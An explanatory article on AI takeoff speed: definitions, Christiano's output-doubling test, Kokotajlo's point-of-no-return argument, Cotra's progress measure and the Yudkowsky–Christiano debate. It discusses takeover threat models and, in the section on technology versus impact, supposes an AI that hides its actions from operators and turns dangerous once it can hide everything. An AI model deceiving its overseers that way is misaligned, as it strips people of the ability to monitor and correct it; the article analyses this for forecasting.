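# Could AI Transform Society Before It Is Superintelligent? Takeoff Speed and Early Disruption

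## The claim and the terms it uses

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Much of the debate about takeoff concerns what a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best people at virtually every cognitive task, would do once it existed. A different claim is that, before then, AI abilities might rise so quickly that they transform society within a few years, while every system still does some important things worse than people do. If so, anyone preparing for superintelligence should expect it to arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

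### Where takeoff starts and ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) credits him with the classic definition of takeoff speed: the time it takes to go from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do, to superintelligence.

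Bostrom drew a curve of machine capability against time and marked levels on it. Takeoff begins at the human baseline, the intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technology of a developed country, which he fixed at its 2014 level so that the mark would not move. Higher up comes the point where one system equals the combined intellect of humanity. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond even that. He sorted takeoffs by length: a slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes, hours or days. For the speed at any moment he wrote a ratio:

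rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow during takeoff, because a promising machine attracts money and people and because AI eventually does much of the improving itself. He therefore thought a slow takeoff was improbable. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* breaks his argument into ten steps and expresses doubt that they support his conclusion. It describes one assumption as the most controversial: either effort will outpace difficulty by enough to start explosive growth before AI does most of its own improving, or AI is close to doing most of its own improving.

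The claim about early transformation belongs in Bostrom's moderate takeoff category. He expected turbulence in such a takeoff, because cheap digital minds might flood labour markets over a few years and laid-off workers might take to the streets to demand benefits or a guaranteed income.

A single curve requires a single number for ability, but real systems are "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that are highly competent in some areas and make many errors in neighbouring ones, so there is no obvious date when such a system becomes "human-level". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a system on ten cognitive faculties, including memory and social cognition, against a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Someone could reasonably call a system human-level when it beats the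 median person on nine faculties but fails the tenth, when it beats the median on all ten, or when it reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. A system might reach these three thresholds years apart.

Other definitions set different thresholds. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard and scores systems from 0 to 100 percent. AI in 2025 was less versatile than such an adult but far better at some tasks. Tests of this kind require a system to match humans on every ability measured, so, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, a system with a serious gap in an ability such as long-term memory does not pass, however well it does elsewhere. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, the researcher Tom Davidson weights each cognitive task by what people earned doing it in 2020. He counts AI as able to do a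 task only if organisations could profitably fit it into their work within a year. On his measure, lacking an ability that nobody pays for would hardly matter.

Under a strict definition, AGI is a machine at least as good as people at every mental skill. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes that such a machine would be much better than people at many of those skills. Takeoff measured from that point therefore starts late, perhaps years after machines have overtaken people at most of the work that matters. A looser definition makes takeoff look longer because it sets an earlier starting point. Cotra thinks this distorts actual forecasts because the people who expect AGI soonest tend to mean a milder version of it, which exaggerates how long they expect takeoff to last.

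The word "superintelligence" also lacks a fixed meaning. Cotra observes that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence must be without naming feats it should achieve in the physical world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the word for two milestones: the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can fully automate AI research and development, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An SAR might be brilliant at AI research and mediocre at much else. If such a system upended the software industry, it would count as superintelligence in Mowshowitz's sense but not yet in Bostrom's.

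The claim depends on how much time passes between the first AI able to disrupt society and the first AI that greatly exceeds the best people at virtually everything. That interval can begin before any system qualifies as AGI.

### Speed, jumps and early change

Arguments about takeoff often treat three questions as one: how fast AI abilities rise, whether they jump, and whether the world changes before superintelligence arrives. A jump, or discontinuity, is a gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend.

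The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes fast progress from sudden jumps. World output over the last ten thousand years fits one accelerating curve, although the Industrial Revolution looks like a jump on a chart that spans millennia. Guns were at first worse weapons than crossbows and improved incrementally, even when industry sped up the improvements. Nuclear weapons were a jump because a chain reaction requires many breakthroughs together, and a project that lacks one of them produces little of use.

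Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that self-improving AI would behave more like a nuclear bomb: its progress would either die out or keep accelerating. The essay accepts that a machine above human level in every relevant skill would improve very fast. That leaves open how the world reaches that point, since AI that speeds up research a little could come before AI that speeds it up a lot.

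The terms "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" are confusing because the "slow" side expects AI to disrupt society sooner than the "fast" side does. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known defender of slow takeoff, tests for it by whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. He expects "merely very powerful" AI to come before "incredibly powerful" AI, probably by years. The "slow" side may also expect superintelligence sooner, because on a smooth path the acceleration begins before AI reaches human level.

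Whether AI changes society early is a separate question. Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact and argues that either can be faster than the other. Four cases show how freely the answers to these questions combine.

Christiano expects AI abilities to rise steeply and smoothly, with people using each generation of AI as it arrives. AI that raises annual economic growth to about 50 percent would come before AI that raises it to 100 percent, and superintelligence would arrive in a world already very different from today's.

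The rise can also be steep and smooth without much early change. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If, to use invented numbers, the AI part begins at 0.1 percent of today's output and triples every year, it reaches 2.7 percent after three years, which most people would not notice, and 73 percent after six. A superintelligence that appeared after three years would therefore enter an economy that AI had barely changed.

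A jump does not necessarily rule out early change. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, imagines one in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, in which a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and produces a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is worse than people at recognising and handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour. It is too expensive to transform the economy quickly but clever enough to neutralise its opponents, so power shifts while growth picks up only gradually.

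Finally, even if AI abilities improve slowly over decades, society could still change early, because existing tools take time to spread and may have large effects once they do. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) wrote that widespread use of the surveillance technology and autonomous weapons that already existed could permanently change policing and war without further technical advances.

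### Grades of disruption

The last two cases involve very different kinds of change from a doubling of world output, and people who disagree about whether AI will "transform society" may have different amounts of change in mind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank transformative changes by how much of life they affect and how extreme they are. All of them are practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. At the lowest level, AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. At the middle level, it changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. At the top level, it changes the long-run trend in measures of human welfare, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

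Their scale does not specify how quickly change happens, but the claim about early disruption depends on speed. *Sectoral disruption* means that AI upends one profession, industry or piece of infrastructure within a year or two. *Society-wide transformation* means that growth, work, security or government changes on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In economic terms, Davidson suggests this means roughly a tenfold rise in the rate of growth, a threshold that a technology as important as electricity would not meet.

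People could also lose the ability to change course, whatever the size of AI's economic effect. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when those trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it much. He expects people to lose this ability gradually, and thinks the loss may come years before economic growth speeds up, because capturing a government could take less time than building factories.

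Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not speed up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and the rest of his case consists of scenarios he invented. But the precedent is enough to show that ordinary-looking growth figures are poor evidence that nothing irreversible has happened.

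Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether AI could bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution without causing smaller disruptions first to serve as a warning.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument goes as follows:

1. Systems that surpass people at much important work, but not all of it, will come before superintelligence.
2. Progress through that range will take years or less.
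3. Such uneven ability is enough to disrupt society.
4. People will put it to use before superintelligence arrives.

Someone can reject any one of these premises and keep the rest. If the important skills are closely related and arrive together, premise 1 fails. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about an AI catastrophe expect AGI very soon but a transformed world very late, which amounts to doubting premise 3 or premise 4.

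Premise 2 makes premise 4 harder to satisfy. Davidson notes that a slower takeoff leaves more time for systems short of AGI to transform the world, so a faster one leaves less. Let I be the length of the interval, and let L be the deployment lag, the time between an ability existing and its use having large effects. Early disruption requires L < I, and premise 2 makes I small. If I is six months, an AI that takes a year to come into use in hospitals or factories will be obsolete before it has changed them.

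*My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. It gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. If superintelligence arrived three years after AI reached that 90 percent level, there would be a 75 percent chance, by the essay's estimate, that AI would not yet be doing half of knowledge work.

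This probably overstates the difficulty for the argument as a whole. Taking over half of all knowledge work is a demanding standard, and some disruptions, such as an attack on a power grid, don't require such wide adoption. Davidson raises the possibility that the lag will shrink as AI improves, since a more capable system may need less help from the people adopting it. People also have some control over the timing. Bostrom (2026) argues that under many assumptions the best course is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. During such a pause, weaker systems already on the market could keep spreading. The tension between fast progress and slow adoption is therefore a much bigger problem for claims of society-wide economic transformation than for claims of disruption in particular sectors or loss of control over events.

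As of December 2026, AI is well inside the uneven range that premise 1 describes. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved famous conjectures in mathematics and found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. AI has not yet reached the SAR or TED-AI milestones. Mowshowitz, writing in November, put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at not far under 50 percent.

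## How takeoff speed is measured

The best-known measure of takeoff speed comes from "Takeoff speeds", which Christiano published on his blog, *The Sideways View*, on 24 February 2018. He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and as fast if the one-year doubling comes first. He predicted a slow takeoff, and also that output would double over eight years before it doubled over two.

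The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without that condition, the test would almost always be met, because a year in which output doubles normally falls within a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

### Doubling times and growth rates

At roughly its recent growth rate of 3 percent a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years requires 9 percent annual growth, doubling in four requires 19 percent, and doubling in one requires 100 percent. A "slow" takeoff therefore includes four years in which the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does now.

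Christiano described the opposing view as one in which growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent. Yudkowsky rejected that description in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on Christiano's post and the debate that followed. He expects growth to stay near 5 percent until an AI kills everyone within seconds, with no 3,000 percent stage. He is confident that world output will not double over four years before it first doubles in one year, if consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. He argues that world output returns to its trend after most shocks. If he is right, output figures from the last years before takeoff would look the same as if no takeoff were coming.

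Unlike Christiano's test, some measures capture catastrophe as well as growth. METR's pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) whether a large speed-up in AI progress would cause extreme effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving within one year.

Forecasters disagree about whether takeoff will be slow by this test. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked users of the prediction site Metaculus whether this would happen before 2050. In 2025 they put the chance at 43 percent. On a related question whose wording has no 2050 deadline, they put the chance that a four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling at 57 percent.

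### The test applied to history

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether a fast takeoff, as Christiano defines it, would be unprecedented. His rule, in its general form, is that whenever output doubles in n years, it has already completed a doubling in 4n years or less. The group made this comparison at each date in a set of world output estimates from Wikipedia, most of which come from a dataset J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998.

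It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The second case is less certain because estimates for that era are sparse. Just before 10,000 BC, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. Doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace.

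Growth after 1300 also came close to breaking the rule. Output doubled in the next 300 years but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. The rule still held because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in AD 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

Every acceleration in these figures over the last 5,000 years, including the Industrial Revolution, has been gradual by Christiano's standard. This is some support, though not strong support, for expecting the next one to be gradual too. There have been very few large accelerations to check, and one of the two earlier exceptions coincides with the beginning of agriculture, which is among the changes people most often compare with advanced AI.

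### An economy in two parts

In a simple model, AI initially accounts for 1 percent of world output, and everything else grows 3 percent a year. Total output starts at 100, with AI contributing 1 and the rest 99. The table shows total output for two rates of AI growth.

| Years from start | Output if the AI part triples yearly | Growth over the year | Output if the AI part grows tenfold yearly | Growth over the year |
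|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 112 | 12% |
| 2 | 114 | 9% | 205 | 83% |
| 3 | 135 | 19% | 1,108 | 440% |
| 4 | 192 | 42% | 10,111 | 812% |
| 5 | 358 | 86% | – | – |

If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins about 4.3 years in, when AI produces nearly as much as the rest of the economy. Over the preceding four years, AI output grows from just over 1 to 109 and the rest grows from 100 to 112, so total output grows about 2.2-fold. Takeoff counts as slow because total output has doubled over four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

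If the AI part grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins after 1.1 years, when AI is still 11 percent of the economy. In the preceding four years, the rest of the economy grew by 13 percent, and AI, starting from almost nothing, added 12 percent on top of that. Takeoff counts as fast because total output rose only about 26 percent over those four years instead of doubling.

Whether takeoff is slow or fast depends on how quickly the AI part grows, and with these figures the boundary is about 3.2-fold growth a year. AI's starting share affects only the date. If AI had begun at 0.1 percent and tripled each year, the same events would have happened about two years later.

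The tripling case supports the argument in *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* that AI may barely affect the economy until shortly before it transforms it. Growth of 5 percent and then 9 percent could be mistaken for an ordinary boom. Growth is clearly too fast for that only in the third year, when it reaches 19 percent, and that year ends about fifteen months before the one-year doubling begins. People living through this "slow" takeoff would therefore have little more than a year's warning from the growth figures. The essay also makes the stronger claim that AGI could develop slowly and still fail Christiano's test. In this model, that would happen only if AI output grew more than about 3.2-fold a year.

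Christiano's reply to the essay uses nearly the same calculation. If AI can fully replace people and its output triples every year, total output first doubles within one year as AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI goes from producing almost nothing to matching human output, which nearly doubles the total, and growth in human output completes the doubling. He put the boundary between slow and fast takeoff at roughly threefold annual growth in AI output, and thought AI output was already growing faster than that when he wrote. He had also raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, with almost all of that probability on outcomes close to the boundary.

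Christiano nonetheless expected takeoff to be slower in the real economy than in the model. The model adds AI output to human output, but at present the two are complements, meaning each is worth more in combination with the other. If AI handles short tasks well and long ones badly, it raises output early by making people more productive, but later growth is limited by how much of the long work people can do. He gave about a 30 percent chance that this effect alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Capital also limits growth, since doubling the number of AI researchers does not double the number of computers on which they run experiments.

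Christiano also concedes in his reply that the result may depend on how output is valued. Most AI systems might work on improving AI, while only a small minority of people do. The AI sector would look large early on if that research were valued at the high wages it commands, but small if it were valued like other mental work. Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some reasonable measures of output and slow by others.

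### What output figures leave out

Prices cause a similar problem. To add up unlike goods, statisticians weight them by price, which can hide very large gains in some of them. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, split evenly between things AI can make and things it cannot. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same money buys 2.0 times as much. The further thousandfold improvement barely raises measured output, although a world in which software or drug designs cost almost nothing might be very different from one in which they are merely cheap. The example assumes that people keep buying the goods in fixed proportions. If they bought far more of the cheap ones, measured output would rise further.

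Some AI output has no price. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists free digital products and changes in quality among the things that will make GDP harder to interpret. Its larger criticism is that an economy could record extraordinary productivity while ownership becomes concentrated and workers lose bargaining power. The same technical abilities could instead shorten working hours and expand health care, and output would be similar in both cases.

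Output figures also don't show how capable AI has become. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that if AI progressed very fast inside laboratories but was adopted slowly, the progress would have no immediate economic effect, and outsiders would have few ways of noticing it.

### Power before growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return, the event he thinks matters most, may come before economic growth speeds up. He reasons that some AI abilities will speed up growth after a delay and some could bring about the point of no return after a delay, but the abilities may differ, and so may the delays. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide therefore has to show that the abilities are closely linked and that the delays are similar.

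He gives several ways power could shift first. New abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction might pay $1 million a day for one brilliant AI adviser. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market, so that it adds little to growth. A company that dismisses the risks could use its own models to win the public argument about safety.

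These cases are invented, and a long list of possibilities doesn't make any one of them likely. Kokotajlo considers the objection that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come first. He answers that growth would visibly accelerate only if AI automated an unusually large share of human tasks. If that share is 30 percent, he thinks AI might by then also be able to do whatever one of the disasters requires. The 30 percent is a guess, but his point is sound because growth in world output requires AI to be useful across much of the economy, while a seizure of power might require only a few abilities.

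Output might fall at first. In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Matthew Barnett cites a textbook by economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who report that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly restructuring and can initially reduce output and employment.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent, European colonialism, is weaker than it first appeared. Christiano replied in the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth was already unusual by 1700. He used population figures, which go back further and, he thought, are more reliable for single countries than for the world. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported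 his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth should speed up there first.

Christiano and Kokotajlo still disagreed about AI. Christiano continued to expect growth to accelerate before any point of no return, partly because companies can develop and release AI products much faster than earlier products. A company could then deploy a system widely and affect the economy in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. Their disagreement is about how quickly people will put AI to use, which cannot be determined from output statistics until it has happened.

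Kokotajlo would define slow takeoff by conditions in the period leading up to the point of no return. Takeoff is slower the more these five hold:

- smaller AI failures have come first, and people can learn from them;
- the important AI systems are varied, as opposed to being copies of one model;
- many people are alarmed about the risks;
- several projects are near the front;
- the world is already changing quickly and strangely.

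He illustrates the difference with a world in which new technology takes years to spread. Profitable but limited AI systems have alarmed everyone, and there have been many warning failures. The point of no return then passes while growth is still 3 percent a year, and growth later jumps to 300 percent without a period at 30 percent. Takeoff in that world is slow by his five conditions and fast by Christiano's test, and AI has disrupted society early.

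Kokotajlo admits that his definition is imprecise, but he prefers it to a precise measure of the wrong thing. But two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the world had become strange enough, and the five conditions need not occur together. As a more concrete substitute, he favours the market value of the leading AI companies over world output. Investors pay for expected profits, so share prices can move years before production does.

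### Years of progress per year

Cotra also measures takeoff by its effects on the outside world, but she counts progress in physical technology. Her starting point is the average pace of the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace they would make in each calendar year. People who disagree about takeoff would draw very different curves:

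- **Fast takeoff.** The curve stays low at first and then shoots up. AI that fully automates AI research improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, and during those months physical technology hardly changes. The resulting system then produces, in months, weeks or even days, inventions that would have taken people centuries.
- **Slow takeoff.** The curve starts to rise before AI can do all of the scientists' work, and climbs over several years. AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only once machines have also taken over the physical work behind it, such as making chips and running factories. The world becomes unrecognisable within years.
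- **No takeoff.** The curve stays close to one year of progress per year. AI speeds up research modestly, or merely keeps it from slowing down.

On the slow curve, people see robots and new factories before AI can do all of science. On the fast curve, the physical world still looks normal when superintelligence arrives, although AI abilities have been rising steeply and smoothly for years inside AI companies. Superintelligence would then surprise people who judge AI progress by visible changes in technology.

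In an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2026, Cotra said there was a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers. She likened this to 10,000 years of progress in 25 years, or about 400 years of progress per calendar year. Some people she talks to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth at its peak, while others expect the economy to grow by 1,000 percent a year or more.

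Stating forecasts this way makes it easier to see disagreements that the word "AGI" obscures. Cotra described a panel on which about seven of ten speakers expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything people can do, yet eight of the ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed some of them, they retreated to a much milder idea of AGI.

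Her measure also shows why a short lead could matter. If each year brought 400 years of progress at the old pace, a country six months ahead in AI would have technology 200 years ahead of its rivals'. Cotra thinks a gap of centuries in weapons technology would probably give that country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else.

There is no agreed way to decide how many years of progress a new battery represents, and the comparison gets harder as technology moves further from anything people would have built without AI. A bigger limitation for the claim that AI could transform society before it is superintelligent is that much of what weaker AI might do, from replacing office workers to influencing elections, requires no new physical technology.

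### If society changes and output does not

Suppose several large countries use AI to watch their whole populations and to do most of the work of their police and intelligence services. Within two years their citizens can no longer remove the people in power, while world output keeps growing at 3 percent a year. This would be early disruption, yet most of the measures in the table would show little sign of it. Two of them track AI itself. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. METR's threshold is AI progress at more than three times its recent rate.

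| Measure | What it would show | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's output test | No takeoff so far | At 3 percent growth, output doubles in neither four years nor one |
| World energy use (METR) | No extreme change | Surveillance adds some demand for electricity, far short of a doubling |
| Years of physical progress per year (Cotra) | About one, as on the no-takeoff curve | The change uses existing cameras, networks and computers |
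| Time from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks (Davidson) | Possibly a takeoff under way, but no sign of the political change | It tracks what AI could readily do across the economy |
| Rate of AI progress (METR) | Either a normal rate or a fast one | Governments could do this with new AI or with AI that already exists |
| Market value of AI companies (Kokotajlo) | Probably a rise, but an ambiguous one | Investors might expect large profits from AI with or without political change |
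| Five conditions before the point of no return (Kokotajlo) | Major upheaval; slow takeoff if warnings and public alarm came first | Fast and strange change in the world is itself one of the conditions |

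## Whether weaker systems will matter before superintelligence arrives

Early disruption requires a period in which AI can do much important work but does not yet greatly exceed the best people at everything. Christiano thinks AI will already be transforming the world during such a period. Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will come first but thinks they may change little until one crosses a threshold, after which events will move too fast for anyone to respond.

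### Christiano's argument

The argument of Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, comes down to four steps:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version, so someone builds it first.
2. Many people are already trying to make AI useful, and they will invest more as AGI gets closer. They won't leave a slightly worse version of AGI unbuilt for long.
3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
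4. The world will therefore change radically before an incredibly intelligent AI exists.

Slightly worse versions are usually possible because most technologies combine many small innovations, and leaving out a few makes the product worse but rarely useless. People also have a financial reason to build them. Christiano argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Someone could have gained a large military advantage in the same way.

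Investment matters to the argument because some inventions did arrive without useful forerunners. Nuclear weapons did so for physical reasons, and the aeroplane partly because hardly anyone was working on it. Within a fairly short time, the Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and worked out how to control the craft, and they had few competitors who might have reached the same point in smaller stages. A field that attracts as much money as AI leaves fewer intermediate steps untried. Anyone who expects a jump in AI has to think either that the technology itself makes one likely, as it did with nuclear weapons, or that a crowded field will still miss something important.

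Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore brings more change early on. If superintelligence arrives in 2035, AI might raise world growth to 10 percent by 2031 and 30 percent by 2033 in a slow takeoff, whereas in a fast one growth might still be 3 percent in 2034. Yudkowsky (2021) calls this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a fast takeoff don't necessarily expect superintelligence in the same year. If they expect it in 2030, they expect AI to transform the world a year before growth reaches 10 percent in Christiano's scenario. Yudkowsky has a point about calendar dates, but early disruption depends on the order of events, which Christiano describes correctly.

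### From technology to impact

Yudkowsky accepts that any powerful AI will have slightly less advanced predecessors. He denies that a predecessor with 95 percent of the technology must have 95 percent of the ability, or even 10 percent of the impact. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go performance. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile was almost identical but could not sustain one.

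In some circumstances, a small gain in ability can also cause a large change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, since they might catch it. If it improves slightly and can hide everything, it no longer has that reason, and to its operators a system that seemed harmless has suddenly become dangerous.

These examples show that Christiano's inference can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Most concern a single product or event. AlphaGo also appeared when a large laboratory took up a problem that mostly small teams and individual programmers had worked on, and Christiano would expect rapid gains in that situation. Yudkowsky concedes that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement. A company might sell superhuman translation for six months before someone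 builds a lethal AI. He thinks this would make no difference to whether humanity survives, but even if he is right, it could upend the translation profession.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite reason for expecting a jump is the difference between people and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one and has much the same structure, yet only people build reactors and spacecraft. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware and stresses that our ancestors' brains improved a little at a time. If small steps in hardware produced such a large difference in ability, small steps in AI might do the same.

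The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with unremarkable results, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and people. The seven million years between chimpanzees and people are about 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and the essay calculates that the same share of the history of AI research is about one year. It admits that the comparison is very forced. But if AI did go from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, it would have no time to double world output before reaching human level.

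Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technological skill. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at it never spread. Once such abilities began to help our ancestors survive, improvement was easy and fast. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they will make the easy improvements as soon as they find them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. Sales leap from almost nothing to millions when it finally opens one, but a company that cared about profit would have done so much earlier.

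Developers might miss easy improvements too. A reply in the discussion of *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that progress would still be continuous, because even if people were no better at optimising than evolution, they would still judge AI by its usefulness. This is convincing for abilities people test and pay for, but less reassuring about abilities nobody is trying to improve, such as deceiving operators, which could rise quickly as a side effect.

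Yudkowsky grants that trying to build general systems should change the curve at least somewhat. But he argues that some small design changes can unlock a huge range of abilities together, and that AI developers might come across one. His evidence is that a fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape produced a brain that could chip stone axes and later, with no new brain design, run a nuclear programme.

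Christiano's reply removes much of the reason to expect this, though it does not rule it out, because human evolution is poor evidence of how quickly usefulness rises when people are trying to increase it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises his reply but reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. It adds that settling the question would have few implications for AI safety work, since even Christiano expects a much faster takeoff than anyone with a mainstream view does.

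People also disagree about what gave humans their advantage over chimpanzees. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that it was mainly the ability to copy one another, which let them accumulate techniques over generations. Chimpanzees outperform people on some tests of working memory. Language models learn from the written part of what people have accumulated. If Henrich is right, the models already have much of what separated people from chimpanzees, and a similar jump would add less.

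Another version of the objection is based on differences between people. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was about average in size, but he contributed vastly more to science and technology than the average person, so a modest improvement might take AI from ordinary to extraordinary. Christiano thought his reply still applied, but less strongly, because evolution has come closer to selecting for technical ability in people than it did in chimpanzees.

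He tried to estimate the gap by analogy with running. In the half-marathon results he looked at, a runner four standard deviations above average was about 50 percent faster than an average one. He then checked how long the land speed record took to rise by 50 percent. It went from 40 miles an hour in 1898 to 60 in 1899, 90 in 1904, 135 in 1922, 200 in 1927, 300 in 1935 and 450 in 1964. If eight years is typical and information technology improves ten times as fast as industry, AI would go from average human ability to von Neumann's level in about ten months. Christiano admitted that the steps were closer together than he had expected and that the exercise was becoming a parody of itself. The estimate is very weak evidence, but it shows a gap in the gradualist case, because progress can be smooth and still leave only months between AI that matches an ordinary worker and AI that outclasses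 the best.

### A missing insight or a faster algorithm

Perhaps AGI depends on a discovery nobody has made yet, and systems without it will never matter much. Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which combined many existing ideas so well that it shocked specialists who had already seen the first AlphaFold. Christiano replies that such cases are uncommon in the history of technology and that past AI applications have depended relatively little on key insights. A single project may improve suddenly when its engineers learn a trick that others already know, but the best system in the field rarely improves that way because the leading projects have already made the easy gains.

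Yudkowsky framed the disagreement in terms of secrets, an idea he took from the investor Peter Thiel. In these terms, Christiano is right only if the route to AGI is not a secret, meaning that nobody can spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before someone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks technology often develops differently, and that a trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive system is an odd prototype outside the mainstream. Christiano expects that system to be an ordinary example of technology that is already earning trillions. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

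A more exact version of the missing-insight argument comes from computer science. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and someone finds another that takes about n log n. For a problem with a million items, the work falls from a trillion steps to about 20 million, a 50,000-fold gain. If AI currently does some crucial calculation the slow way, and computers are already powerful enough, a single discovery like this could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

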